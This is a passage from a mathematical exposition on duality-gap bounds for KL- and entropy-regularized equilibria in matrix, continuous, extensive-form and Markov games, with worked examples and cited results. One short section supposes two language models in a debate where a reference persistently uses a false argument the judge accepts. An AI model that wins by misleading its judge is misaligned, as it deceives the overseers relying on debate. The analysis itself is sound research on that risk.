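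The shift makes both players exploitable. Player 1 can now earn 0.2 + 0.162τ by playing bottom, and player 2 can hold player 1 to 0.2 − 0.162τ by playing right. The duality gap is the difference, about 0.324τ, which is less than a quarter of the general bound of 1.386τ. Solving the softmax equations numerically gives a gap of 0.195 at τ = 1, 0.0322 at τ = 0.1 and 0.00324 at τ = 0.01. The linear formula is accurate at the two lower temperatures but too high at τ = 1.

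The constant in front of τ follows from the log-ratio identity. As the temperature falls, the regularized equilibrium approaches a Nash equilibrium (x°, y°), and player 1's gain from deviating, divided by τ, approaches

max log( x°(a)/ρ₁(a) ) − KL(x°‖ρ₁)

Player 2's term has the same form. Each term measures how unevenly the Nash strategy departs from the reference. In this example, the largest log-ratio is log(0.6/0.5) = 0.182 and the KL divergence is 0.020, so their difference is 0.162 for each player, as before. If both references assign probability 0.9 to their first action, the constant is 2.08.

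Actions that the Nash strategy never uses drop out of this formula. The constant is therefore zero if the Nash strategy plays the actions it uses in the same proportions as the reference does. This holds for a strict pure equilibrium, where each player uses only one action. It also holds for rock-paper-scissors with a fourth action, "pass", that loses 1 to rock, paper or scissors and draws with itself. With uniform references, the regularized equilibrium plays rock, paper and scissors equally often, and pass exp(−1/τ) times as often as each of them. The duality gap is 2/(3·exp(1/τ) + 1).

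| Game | τ = 1 | τ = 0.1 | General bound at τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-action game above | 0.195 | 0.032 | 0.14 |
| Rock-paper-scissors with pass | 0.22 | 0.00003 | 0.28 |

The second game's gap is larger than the first's at τ = 1 but a thousand times smaller at τ = 0.1, although its players also randomize.

So and Ma (2025), in *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational*, show that unused actions behave this way much more generally. They consider quasi-strict Nash equilibria, in which every unused action has a strictly lower payoff than the used ones. If the regularized equilibria approach such an equilibrium, an entropy penalty makes the probability of the unused actions vanish exponentially in 1/τ. Any error proportional to τ then comes from the smaller game that remains, in which the players use all of their actions.

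The constant can also be large. Suppose two players each name a number from 1 to 100. If the numbers match, player 2 pays player 1 an amount equal to 1/40 for a match on 1 and 1 for any other match. In equilibrium, each player names a number with probability inversely proportional to the payment for matching on it, so both name 1 about 29% of the time and every other number 0.7% of the time. With uniform references, the duality gap approaches 5.25τ as the temperature falls, compared with a general bound of 9.21τ. A gap of 5.25τ is almost exactly the largest possible in any game with 100 actions per player, so a single game can stay near the worst case at every sufficiently low temperature. However, the value of this game is only 0.007, and 5.25τ becomes an accurate estimate only when τ is small compared with that value.

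Some games have many Nash equilibria, and then the constant depends on which one the regularized equilibrium approaches. When both players have the same temperature, it approaches the one with the smallest total KL divergence from the references. If each player switches from the regularized equilibrium to any Nash strategy while the other stays fixed, the sum of their gains in the original game cannot be negative, because Nash strategies secure the value of the game. This sum is also at most τ times the resulting increase in total KL. So the regularized equilibrium never has a larger total KL than any Nash equilibrium, and this also holds in the limit. With uniform references, the limit is the Nash equilibrium with the highest entropy. *The Curvature Shadow* (Leal, 2026) reports that regularized solvers also select this equilibrium in practice, including Regularized Nash Dynamics, a training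 method for game-playing programs.

### Games with a continuum of actions

If a game's actions are points in a continuous space, there are infinitely many of them and the general bound is useless. There is usually no margin Δ either, because some actions are arbitrarily close to optimal. Weed mentions Philippe Rigollet's observation that in an infinite-dimensional version of the linear program, the error shrinks only in proportion to τ.

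Nguyen and colleagues find that the dimension of the action space takes over the role of log n. They study games on a torus, where each coordinate of an action is an angle, with d₁ coordinates for player 1 and d₂ for player 2. Their rates depend on how abruptly the payoff can change:

| Payoff | Worst-case duality gap |
|---|---|
| Changes by at most L·(distance)^α | at least of order τ(d₁ + d₂)/α; at most of order τ(d₁ + d₂)·log(L/τ)/α |
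| Smooth, with a sparse and non-degenerate equilibrium | τ(d₁ + d₂)/2, plus a term of order τ² |

For the first class, they leave open whether the extra logarithm is necessary.

The factor of one half for smooth payoffs follows from a short calculation. Near the best action, the payoff falls by ½cz² at distance z along one coordinate, where c is the curvature. The softmax density is then proportional to exp(−cz²/(2τ)), so z is normally distributed with variance τ/c. The average loss per coordinate is ½c·(τ/c) = τ/2. The curvature cancels because a sharper peak increases the loss from a mistake of a given size but also makes that mistake rarer. The same calculation for a payoff that falls as |z|^α gives τ/α for a single coordinate, consistent with the first row.

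With 1,000 grid points per coordinate, a player with d coordinates has 1000ᵈ actions, so the general bound for that player is 6.9τd. The smooth formula gives 0.5τd, however fine the grid is.

Wang and Chizat (2022) define "sparse" and "non-degenerate" equilibria in *An Exponentially Converging Particle Method for the Mixed Nash Equilibrium*. In a sparse equilibrium, each player mixes over finitely many points. It is non-degenerate if every other point is strictly worse for that player and the player's payoff curves downward in every direction from each point used. Sparsity is guaranteed, for example, if the equilibrium is unique and the payoff is a finite sum of terms, each the product of a function of one player's action and a function of the other's.

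In their abstract, Nguyen and colleagues state the smooth formula for every game of this kind. That is too broad, because a player who mixes several points also incurs the mismatch error from the two-action game. In a continuous version of that game, each player chooses an angle θ, which counts as playing the first action with probability (1 + cos θ)/2 and earns that player a bonus of cos 2θ. The bonus is highest at 0 and at half a turn, so these two angles act as the two actions, and the Nash equilibrium uses them with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6. The equilibrium is unique, sparse and non-degenerate. With one coordinate per player, the smooth formula gives a duality gap of τ at low temperature. But the two peaks in each player's payoff must also differ in height by 0.405τ to produce the 40–60 split, which adds 0.324τ and brings the actual gap to about 1.32τ. The formula is right when each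 player's equilibrium strategy is a single point, and otherwise it is a lower bound on the gap for small τ.

### Why a small gap need not mean a nearby equilibrium

The duality gap can be small even if the players' strategies are far from every Nash equilibrium. Su and colleagues use the following family of two-action games, due to Yang Cai and colleagues, in which δ is a small positive number:

| Player 1 \ Player 2 | Left | Right |
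|---|---|---|
| Top | ½ + δ | ½ |
| Bottom | 0 | 1 |

Player 1 receives the payoff. In the only Nash equilibrium, player 1 plays top with probability 1/(1 + δ) and player 2 plays left with probability 1/(2 + 2δ). At δ = 0.01, these are 99% and 49.5%.

If player 2 always plays left, which is about as far as possible from playing it half the time, player 1 can earn at most 0.51. The value of the game is 0.505, so player 2's exploitability is only 0.005. At δ = 0 it would be zero, because any strategy that plays left at least half the time is then a Nash strategy. An arbitrarily small change in one payoff reduces this range of Nash strategies to a single one, but barely changes any strategy's exploitability.

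In any game with finitely many actions, the gap does limit the distance, up to a constant:

duality gap ≥ c · (distance to the nearest Nash equilibrium)

Su and colleagues trace this property, a form of metric subregularity, to earlier work on problems with flat-sided feasible regions. The constant c is positive and depends on the game but not on the strategies. In this game, with δ = 0.01 and Euclidean distance between probability vectors, c is at most 0.007. In the other direction, strategies close to a Nash equilibrium always have a small gap, with a constant set by the size of the payoffs.

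The regularized equilibrium is at most τ(log m + log n)/c from a Nash equilibrium, which is the general bound divided by c. In this game at τ = 0.01, that limit is at least 1.96, which exceeds the distance between the Nash equilibrium and any other pair of strategies. The actual distance is much smaller but still large relative to the duality gap. With uniform references, player 2 plays left 53.9% of the time instead of 49.5%, a distance of about 0.06, while the gap is 0.0012. At τ = 0.1, player 2 plays left 71% of the time and the gap is 0.048.

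Converting a gap into a distance can be even worse in the quantum games that Su and colleagues study, where the set of strategies has a curved boundary. They prove that the gap is at least a constant times some whole-number power of the distance. The power is 1 if the game has an equilibrium in which both players' states have full rank, the quantum counterpart of using every action. Without such an equilibrium, their result does not rule out a higher power. If the power were 2, a gap of 0.0001 could correspond to a distance on the order of 0.01, even with a moderate constant.

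## Tighter bounds from the reference policy's strength and coverage

The bound τ(log m + log n) does not depend on how well the reference policies play. In practice the reference is often a trained policy that is already hard to exploit, and a strong penalty keeps the players close to it, so a higher temperature can make the regularized equilibrium less exploitable.

### References that are already strong

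Kubicek and colleagues prove two theorems about this case. They study programs that go on training in the middle of a game, starting from a finished policy that also serves as the reference, and they ask how much damage the extra training can do. Let ε be the duality gap of the two references, and let R be the largest payoff in absolute value. Then the regularized equilibrium (x\*, y\*) satisfies

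KL(x\*‖ρ₁) + KL(y\*‖ρ₂) ≤ ε/τ

duality gap of (x\*, y\*) ≤ ε + R·√(4ε/τ)

To prove the first inequality, recall that any strategy falls short of the regularized best response by exactly τ times its KL divergence from it. Apply this to the references themselves, which pay no penalty:

ρ₁ᵀAy\* = x\*ᵀAy\* − τ·KL(x\*‖ρ₁) − τ·KL(ρ₁‖x\*)

x\*ᵀAρ₂ = x\*ᵀAy\* + τ·KL(y\*‖ρ₂) + τ·KL(ρ₂‖y\*)

Subtracting the first line from the second gives

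x\*ᵀAρ₂ − ρ₁ᵀAy\* = τ·[ KL(x\*‖ρ₁) + KL(ρ₁‖x\*) + KL(y\*‖ρ₂) + KL(ρ₂‖y\*) ]

On the left, x\* is one reply to ρ₂ and y\* is one reply to ρ₁. The best replies would make the difference equal to ε, so it is at most ε. The four divergences therefore sum to at most ε/τ, a slightly stronger result than the theorem states.

For the second inequality, let x′ and y′ be best responses to y\* and x\* in the original game, and split the duality gap into three parts:

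x′ᵀAy\* − x\*ᵀAy′ = x′ᵀA(y\* − ρ₂) + (x′ᵀAρ₂ − ρ₁ᵀAy′) + (ρ₁ − x\*)ᵀAy′

The middle part is at most ε. Each outer part is at most R times the sum of the absolute changes in one player's probabilities, and Pinsker's inequality limits that sum to √(2·KL). The two players' KLs total at most ε/τ, and the sum of the two square roots is largest when the KLs are equal. Each square root is then at most √(ε/τ), so the outer parts add up to at most 2R√(ε/τ), or R√(4ε/τ).

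The proof bounds the divergences in both directions, so applying Pinsker's inequality to each direction improves the last term to R√(2ε/τ). Adding a constant to every payoff changes neither the equilibrium nor the gap, so R can also be half the difference between the largest and smallest payoffs, which is ½ for payoffs between 0 and 1.

### The middle range, where neither bound helps

The reference-strength bound of Kubicek and colleagues falls towards ε as τ grows, while the log bound falls towards zero as τ shrinks. Suppose payoffs lie between −1 and 1, each player has a million actions and a uniform reference, and the references have a gap of ε = 0.01. The two bounds cross at τ = 0.038, where both equal 1.04, and no pair of strategies can have a gap above 2. The log bound guarantees a gap of at most 0.1 only when τ is below 0.0036, and the reference-strength bound does so only when τ is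 above 4.9.

As the reference gets stronger, the height at which the bounds cross falls only slowly, because it is about the cube root of 4R²ε(log m + log n). Lowering it to 0.1 in this example would require ε of about 0.000009.

The following game shows that part of this weakness is real. Player 1 has a million actions, half of them copies of A and half copies of B. Player 2 has 999,998 copies of an ordinary action, one action that counters A, and one that counters B.

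| Player 1 \ Player 2 | Ordinary | Counter to A | Counter to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | −1 | 1 |
| B | −0.01 | 1 | −1 |

The value of the game is 0. Player 1's uniform reference earns 0 against every strategy, so Player 2 cannot exploit it. Player 2's uniform reference almost always plays the ordinary action and loses 0.01 to A, so ε = 0.01.

At τ = 0.04, player 1 plays A 62% of the time to collect the 0.01. Player 2 could win 0.24 per round by always countering A, but the penalty for concentrating on one action in a million is larger than that gain. Player 2 therefore counters A only 0.04% of the time, and the duality gap is 25 times that of the reference policies.

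| τ | Log bound | Reference-strength bound | Actual gap in this game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.028 | 6.3 | 0.009 |
| 0.01 | 0.28 | 2.0 | 0.09 |
| 0.04 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 2.8 | 0.64 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 28 | 0.21 | 0.02 |

So a nearly unexploitable reference can lead to a much more exploitable equilibrium at moderate temperatures. The reference-strength bound still overestimates this increase, especially at high temperatures, where the softmax formula implies that the players' distance from their references is proportional to 1/τ. In a fixed game, the extra gap therefore shrinks faster than the 1/√τ in the bound.

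The theorems also require the references to stay fixed. Some training methods move the reference along with the policy, and small steps can add up to a large change, as Kubicek and colleagues' rock-paper-scissors tests illustrate. If a program retrains only for the rest of a game, assuming the opponent's earlier moves followed a known policy, the theorem limits exploitability in that smaller game. But in the full game, the opponent can violate that assumption, and exploitability can rise further.

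Another way to keep a policy near its reference is to cap the distance directly. *SafeAdapt-Poker* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives its poker program a fixed KL budget for a whole session, and every departure from a frozen anchor policy uses some of it up. In a matrix game, Pinsker's inequality implies that a strategy within B nats of its reference earns at most R√(2B) less than the reference does against any given opponent. Staying close to a weak policy still offers little protection, so the budget has to be judged together with the anchor's strength, which Hu and colleagues measure separately from the program's adaptation.

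### Why ε measures strength and not honesty

An honest reference can have a large ε. Suppose two language models debate in equal roles, and the payoff is player 1's probability of winning. Both references argue only for what they believe, and each wins half the time against the other. If a misleading argument that they cannot rebut wins 90% of debates against either reference, each has an exploitability of 0.4, so ε is 0.8. The gap can never exceed 1, so the reference-strength bound guarantees almost nothing here.

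A dishonest reference can have ε = 0. Suppose the judge always accepts a certain false argument and no reply to it does better than repeating it. If both references use this argument, neither player gains by deviating, so the references are a Nash equilibrium. By the first theorem, the regularized equilibrium then equals the references at every temperature, so both players keep using the false argument.

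When ε is small relative to τ, the regularized equilibrium preserves the reference's behavior, good or bad. With ε = 0.01 and τ = 0.1, the four divergences add up to at most 0.1 nats. Something that a reference does 1% of the time then happens at most about 6% of the time at the equilibrium.

### Opponents with a limited KL budget

Exploitability assumes an opponent who finds the best reply, however unusual it is. Many opponents search less widely and end up with a strategy close to their reference. The bound below covers these opponents. It follows from the equilibrium conditions in a short derivation and is not a published theorem.

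Let x° be a Nash strategy for player 1, which earns at least the value v against anyone. Player 1 prefers x\* to x° in the regularized game, so

x\*ᵀAy\* − τ·KL(x\*‖ρ₁) ≥ v − τ·KL(x°‖ρ₁)

Player 2 prefers y\* to any other strategy y, so

x\*ᵀAy + τ·KL(y‖ρ₂) ≥ x\*ᵀAy\* + τ·KL(y\*‖ρ₂)

Adding the two inequalities cancels x\*ᵀAy\*. The divergences of x\* and y\* from their references are never negative, and dropping them leaves

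v − x\*ᵀAy ≤ τ·[ KL(x°‖ρ₁) + KL(y‖ρ₂) ]

The left side is how far player 1 falls below the value of the game when the opponent plays y. If player 1 has several Nash strategies, the one closest to ρ₁ gives the tightest bound. If the players train at different temperatures, player 1's temperature multiplies the first divergence and player 2's multiplies the second. Lowering player 2's temperature therefore reduces the second term, but also changes the equilibrium.

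One way for an opponent to use a KL budget is to draw n actions from the reference policy and play the best of them. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the resulting policy's KL divergence from the reference is at most log n − (n − 1)/n nats, whatever criterion ranks the samples. Earlier papers had treated this formula as exact. In one of their examples, with two equally likely outcomes, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, however large n is.

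If τ = 0.05 and player 1's Nash strategy is 2 nats from its reference, an opponent who picks the best of 10 samples can push player 1 at most 0.17 below the value of the game. The limit is 0.40 with 1,000 samples and 0.74 with a million.

The bound depends on the strategy the opponent finally plays, not on how the opponent found it. For example, it still applies to an opponent who trained without any penalty but ended up only 3 nats from the reference. To push player 1's payoff L below the value, any opponent needs a strategy at least L/τ − KL(x°‖ρ₁) nats from its reference.

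But an unpenalized opponent doesn't have to stay close to the reference policy. It can always play a single best reply, whose KL divergence from the reference is its surprise, the negative log of its probability under the reference. If the reference is uniform, this equals the log of the number of actions, so the bound again depends on that number.

In the million-action game above, Player 1 loses 0.24 per round at τ = 0.04 to an opponent who always counters A. Against an opponent who searches 1,000 samples from the reference, Player 1 comes out slightly ahead, because that opponent finds the counter in only one search in a thousand and otherwise has to play the ordinary action.

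Optimization theorists use a similar idea when the set of strategies is unbounded. *Accelerated Single-Call Methods for Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (2022) gives the example of two players who choose any real numbers x and y, with payoff xy. Every pair except (0, 0) has an infinite gap, because at least one player can gain without limit by deviating. The paper therefore uses a restricted gap due to Nesterov, which counts only deviations within a fixed distance of the current strategies. The limited-budget bound instead measures distance from the reference policy, in nats.

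### How much of the reference is close to a best response

The surprise bound charges for the single best action, even if thousands of other actions are almost as good. A better measure is the near-best-response mass M(δ), the total probability that the reference gives to actions within δ of the best payoff. The bound in terms of M(δ) is also a short derivation. It starts from the Gibbs variational formula, which restates the softmax calculation as a maximum over all strategies x:

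τ·log Σₐ ρ(a)·exp(u(a)/τ) = max over x of [ Σₐ x(a)u(a) − τ·KL(x‖ρ) ]

Here u(a) is player 1's expected payoff from action a against y\*, and x\* attains the maximum. Any other strategy gives a lower value or the same one. Take the strategy that samples from the reference but keeps only actions within δ of the best. It earns at least max u − δ. It multiplies the probability of every action it keeps by 1/M(δ), so its KL divergence from the reference is log(1/M(δ)). Therefore

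x\*ᵀAy\* − τ·KL(x\*‖ρ₁) ≥ max u − δ − τ·log(1/M(δ))

and, since KL is never negative,

player 1's gain from the best deviation ≤ δ + τ·log(1/M(δ))

The same holds for player 2, and the sum of the two bounds limits the duality gap. Each player's δ can be whatever makes the bound smallest. Suppose player 1 has a million actions and a uniform reference:

| Margin δ | Actions within the margin | Bound at τ = 0.02 | Bound at τ = 0.002 |
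|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.276 | 0.028 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 0.102 | 0.019 |
| 0.05 | 200,000 | 0.082 | 0.053 |

A wide margin is better at the higher temperature because it includes more mass, but at the lower temperature the logarithm adds little, so a narrow margin is better.

Adding copies of a best response no longer loosens the bound. In the million-action game above, all the copies of A tie as player 1's best response, so M(0) is ½. Player 2's best response is a single action in a million. The bound on the gap is therefore τ(log 2 + log 1,000,000). At τ = 0.04 this is 0.58, compared with an actual gap of 0.25 and a log bound of 1.1. Similarly, for a player who writes text, many wordings of one strong argument count together.

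The closest published result concerns continuous games. Domingo-Enrich, Jelassi and colleagues (2020), in *A mean-field analysis of two-player zero-sum games*, study entropy penalties and payoffs that change by at most L per unit of distance. Every action in a small ball around the best one is then nearly as good, so the volume of the ball is a lower limit on the near-best-response mass under a uniform reference. If V is that volume as a fraction of the whole space and K is the range of the payoffs, they guarantee a duality gap of at most g when

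τ ≤ (g/4) / log( 2·(1 − V)/V·(2K/g − 1) )

The theorem gives the ball a radius of g/(2L), but the proof only supports g/(4L). This changes the bound only slightly because the ball's volume appears inside a logarithm.

The mass on near-best responses also explains why Nguyen and colleagues' upper bound for continuous games depends on dimension instead of the number of actions. When a player's action space has d dimensions, the fraction of actions within δ of the best is at least of order (δ/L)ᵈ. Setting δ = τd in the bound then limits that player's gain to order τd·(1 + log(L/(τd))), which matches their upper bound, including the extra logarithm.

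M(δ) depends on y\*, which nobody knows before solving the game. The same problem arises in offline learning, where an algorithm has to find an equilibrium from a fixed set of past games. Earlier guarantees required the data to cover deviations from the unknown equilibrium. *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) instead requires the data to cover deviations by one player while the others follow their known references. But its two-player error bound includes a factor of exp(2/τ), which is about 500 million at τ = 0.1 with payoffs between 0 and 1. The guarantee also counts the penalties as part of the payoff, so it does not limit exploitability in the original game.

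### Exploits that sampling can find

After training, one can look for exploits by drawing actions from the reference and testing them against the trained opponent. Suppose a fraction p of the reference's probability belongs to actions that would earn player 1 at least G more than x\* does against y\*. Putting these actions into the Gibbs formula, in place of the near-best ones, shows that

G ≤ τ·log(1/p)

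Finding such an action takes 1/p samples on average, so an exploit found in about N samples gains at most about τ log N. At τ = 0.05, an exploit that takes 150 samples to find can gain at most 0.25, and finding one that gains 0.5 takes at least 22,000 samples on average. Halving τ squares the number of samples needed to find an exploit of a given size.

The word "about" is needed because a rare action can turn up on the first draw, but a bound on the average gain holds exactly. As in the proof of the log bound, switching gains at most τ times the new strategy's KL divergence from the reference. By Beirami and colleagues' formula, a player who switches to the best of n samples therefore gains at most τ·(log n − (n − 1)/n) on average, which is 0.30 for 1,000 samples at τ = 0.05.

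Failing to find an exploit by sampling is weak evidence that a policy is hard to exploit. At an exact regularized equilibrium, any large exploit must be rare under the reference policy, so sampling will usually miss it. In the million-action game, someone who tested 1,000 of player 2's actions would most likely miss the only one that wins 0.24. An opponent trained by gradient descent, or a person who understands the game, may still find it.

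For the same reason, sampling alone cannot confirm the bound based on M(δ). The margin δ is measured from the true best response, and the best action in a sample may be much worse. If 10% of the samples come within 0.01 of the best one found, the bound appears to be 0.01 + 2.3τ. But if a single unsampled action had a much higher payoff, the true probability mass near the best response would be tiny and the valid bound would be larger.

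## How the bounds grow in games with many moves

The bound τ(log m + log n) also holds for poker or Stratego if m and n count complete plans for the whole game. The number of plans grows so fast with the number of situations that even its logarithm can be large. How much this growth affects the duality gap depends on whether the penalty counts every situation a plan covers or only those that come up in play.

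### Game trees, information sets and plans

A game with several moves forms a tree. *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2024) gives the standard definitions. At each node either a player or chance moves, for example when a card is dealt, and every path ends in a payoff. An information set is a group of nodes that the player to move cannot tell apart. In poker, two nodes that differ only in the opponent's cards belong to the same information set, so the player must act with the same probabilities at both. The theory usually assumes perfect recall, meaning that players never forget what they have seen or done.

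A pure strategy names one action for every information set, including those that are never reached, because an opponent's best reply depends on what the player would do there. With k information sets and n actions at each, a player has nᵏ pure strategies. *What Game Are We Playing?* (Ling, Fang and Kolter, 2018) gives the example of one-card poker, where each player has 26 information sets with two actions each, and therefore 2²⁶ pure strategies, or about 67 million. The natural logarithm of 2²⁶ is about 18, so the general bound on the duality gap is about 36τ for the two players together.

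### A two-move example

Suppose player 1 sends one of 3 texts and player 2, who sees it, replies with one of 4. Player 2 has three information sets, one for each text, and therefore 4³ = 64 plans. With uniform references over plans, player 2's part of the log bound is log 64 = 3 log 4 = 4.16. Player 1's part is log 3 = 1.10, so the bound is 5.26τ.

But player 2 sends only one reply per play. If the penalty is the KL divergence of player 2's reply, averaged over the texts that player 1 actually sends, it is at most log 4 = 1.39, and the bound falls to 2.48τ.

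The two penalties lead to different equilibria. Under the penalty on whole plans, the softmax formula makes player 2's replies to the three texts independent, so the penalty is the unweighted sum of three KL divergences. A reply affects the payoff only when player 1 sends the text it answers. If player 1 sends a text with probability p, the payoff is multiplied by p but the penalty is not, so player 2 replies as if the temperature were τ/p, which is 100τ for a text sent 1% of the time. Under the averaged penalty, both are multiplied by p, so player 2 replies to every text at temperature τ.

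Suppose each text has one right reply, worth 1 to player 2, and three wrong ones, worth 0. By symmetry, player 1 sends each text a third of the time. At τ = 0.2 the two penalties give these results:

| Penalty on player 2 | Temperature of each reply | Right replies | Duality gap | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On whole plans | 0.6 | 64% | 0.36 | 1.05 |
| Averaged over texts sent | 0.2 | 98% | 0.02 | 0.50 |

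The duality gap itself can grow with the number of information sets, not only the bound on it. A softmax player choosing among four actions can lose at most 0.60 times the temperature. Under the penalty on whole plans, player 2's temperature after a text that player 1 sends with probability p is τ/p, so player 2 can lose up to 0.60τ/p there. Player 2 incurs this loss with probability p, so each text can add up to 0.60τ to the duality gap, however rarely player 1 sends it. With three texts the total can reach 1.81τ, compared with 0.60τ under the averaged penalty.

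### Dilated entropy

A large game has too many plans to list, so algorithms use a compact description of a strategy called the sequence form. For each action at each information set, it stores the product of the player's own probabilities up to and including that action. In one-card poker, this takes 52 numbers per player instead of 67 million. The expected payoff keeps the form xᵀAy, which is why proofs for matrix games carry over easily.

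The matching penalty is based on dilated entropy:

Σₛ μ(s) · H(π(·|s))

Here π(·|s) is the player's probability distribution over moves at information set s, H is its entropy, and μ(s) is the probability that the player's own earlier moves lead towards s, ignoring the opponent's moves and chance. In the two-move example, player 2 has no earlier moves, so μ(s) is 1 for all three texts and the dilated entropy is the unweighted sum of the three entropies.

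Ling and colleagues prove that rewarding dilated entropy produces the same behavior as the logit QRE of the reduced normal form. The reduced normal form is the matrix game that treats two plans as one if they differ only in situations that the plans themselves rule out. To prove this equivalence, they start near the bottom of the tree, merge the information sets that can follow an action into a single combined choice, show that the solution stays the same, and repeat until only a matrix game is left.

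Dilated entropy contributes to the duality gap through its diameter, the difference between its largest and smallest values. The smallest value is 0, which a pure plan attains. To find the largest, let N(s) be the number of reduced plans from information set s onwards. N(s) is a sum over the actions at s, and each term is the product of N over the information sets that can come next after that action. The exponential of the largest dilated entropy satisfies the same recursion, so the diameter is the log of the number of reduced plans. If the players have V₁ and V₂ reduced plans, the duality gap is again at most τ(log V₁ + log V₂).

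Rewarding dilated entropy is equivalent to a KL penalty whose reference is uniform over reduced plans, not over the actions at each move. Suppose a player can stop or continue, and after continuing chooses left or right. Two of the three reduced plans continue, so the entropy reward pulls the player towards continuing two thirds of the time. A reference that is uniform at each move would pull the player towards continuing half the time.

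### What the weights on information sets cost

Many algorithms multiply the entropy at each information set by an extra weight, so that the penalty has enough curvature everywhere to stabilize learning. A weight of 10 raises the temperature at that information set tenfold, so the same τ can correspond to very different amounts of regularization in two papers.

*The Power of Regularization in Solving Extensive-Form Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2022) shows that the regularized equilibrium has a duality gap of order τ in the original game. The convergence guarantee for this gap depends on the size of the game through P·‖α‖∞, where P is the combined length of the two players' sequence forms and ‖α‖∞ is the largest weight. Liu and colleagues call this dependence mild but note that the largest weight is usually of order P², which makes the product of order P³. For one-card poker, P³ is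 about a million.

Fan, Kroer and Farina (2024), in *On the Optimality of Dilated Entropy and Lower Bounds for Online Learning*, look for the penalty with the smallest ratio of diameter to curvature. This ratio also matters for exploitability. To keep the duality gap below ε, it is enough to set τ to ε divided by the players' total diameter, and a smaller ratio leaves more curvature at that temperature to speed up learning. They compare three penalties, where Q is the largest number of the player's own decision points that a single plan may have to answer, A is the largest number of actions at one of them, and D is the depth of the tree:

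| Penalty | Ratio of diameter to curvature |
|---|---|
| Dilated entropy with earlier weights | order 2ᴰ·Q²·log A |
| Dilated global entropy | order Q²·log A |
| Dilated entropy with every weight equal to 1 | log of the number of reduced plans, at most of order Q·log A |

The last row shows the penalty that Ling and colleagues use. Fan and colleagues prove that no penalty can improve on it by more than logarithmic factors when players observe the payoffs of all their options. This lower bound concerns learning over the whole strategy set, so a penalty that also depends on how the opponent plays, like the averaged one in the two-move example, could still give a smaller duality gap.

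### Weighting by both players' reach

Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar introduce a penalty of that kind, the bidilated regularizer. It weights each information set by the probability of reaching it, which depends on both players and on chance. If the weights leave out the opponent, an algorithm that learns from sampled games has to divide by the probability that the opponent and chance led there, which makes the estimates very noisy when that probability is tiny. Weighting by the full reach probability avoids this division, because the penalties along a sampled game then add up to the right total on average. In Stratego, whose tree has about 10⁵³⁵ nodes, one sampled game passes through at most 4,000 information sets. An older sampling method that also avoids the division would have to visit more than 10²⁰⁰ of them at every step.

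The matrix-game proof needs one change here, because each player's penalty now depends on both strategies. Write the penalties as P₁(x, y) and P₂(x, y), and the regularized payoff as f = payoff − τP₁ + τP₂. At the equilibrium (x\*, y\*), every deviation x′ and y′ satisfies f(x′, y\*) ≤ f(x\*, y′). Moving the penalties to the right and dropping those with a minus sign gives

payoff(x′, y\*) − payoff(x\*, y′) ≤ τ·[ P₁(x′, y\*) + P₂(x\*, y′) ]

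When x′ and y′ are best responses, the left side is the duality gap. If the references are uniform at every move, each move adds at most the log of the number of actions, so

duality gap ≤ τ·(D₁ log A₁ + D₂ log A₂)

where Dᵢ is the largest number of moves that player i makes in one play and Aᵢ is the largest number of actions at any of them. With other references, the log of the action count gives way to the surprise of the action the best response takes.

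To see how quickly the two bounds separate, suppose two players alternate, both see everything, and each has four actions at every move.

| Moves per player | Bound, penalty on whole plans | Bound, penalty averaged over play |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.9τ | 2.8τ |
| 2 | 35τ | 5.5τ |
| 5 | 2,364τ | 13.9τ |
| 10 | 2.4 million τ | 27.7τ |

With five moves each, guaranteeing a gap of 0.1 takes a temperature of 0.00004 under the first penalty and 0.007 under the second.

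As a side effect, the averaged penalty rewards player 1 in the regularized game whenever player 2 has to depart from its reference. Suppose only one of player 2's four replies beats text A, while all four beat text B. Player 1 loses the original game either way. In the regularized game, player 2 incurs a penalty of τ log 4 to answer A reliably and none to answer B, and player 1 gains the amount of that penalty. With a uniform reference and a low temperature, player 1 sends A four times as often as B. Lowering the temperature further doesn't change this ratio, because both players' penalties shrink by the same factor.

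The reference-strength results of Kubicek and colleagues carry over only in part. If the references have a duality gap of ε, then f(ρ₁, y\*) ≤ f(x\*, ρ₂) implies

P₁(x\*, ρ₂) + P₂(ρ₁, y\*) ≤ ε/τ

Each player therefore stays close to its reference in situations that arise against the opponent's reference. An exploiting opponent can steer the game into other situations, where this inequality does not limit how far the player moves from its reference, so the claimed bound on the duality gap does not follow.

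### Horizon and discount in Markov games

A Markov game is a series of matrix games. Both players see the current state and choose actions, which determine a payoff and the probabilities of the next state. The standard regularized version applies the penalty at each state the players visit, so the penalty is averaged, and the bound depends on how long the game lasts, not on the number of states.

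Cen and colleagues study games without a fixed end, in which a payoff or penalty t rounds ahead counts γᵗ times as much as one now. These weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), and the penalties change the value of any pair of policies by at most

τ·(log m + log n)/(1 − γ)

The same expression bounds the duality gap of the regularized equilibrium. In one of their test games, each player has 20 actions and γ is 0.99, so the bound is 599τ.

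If the payoff in each round is between 0 and 1, the total payoff in that game can reach 100. Adding rounds then raises the bound and the payoff range together, so the bound is still 6τ times the range. If the players instead receive a single payoff at the end, as in chess, the range stays fixed while the bound grows with the number of moves.

A longer horizon also slows the computation. Cen and colleagues' algorithm solves a regularized matrix game at every state, updates the estimated value of each state, and repeats. It needs about 1/(τ(1 − γ)²) steps, up to logarithmic factors. Guaranteeing a duality gap of ε in the original game requires a temperature τ of order (1 − γ)ε/log m, where m is the larger of the two players' action counts, so the number of steps becomes roughly 1/((1 − γ)³ε). At γ = 0.99, the factor 1/(1 − γ)³ is one million.

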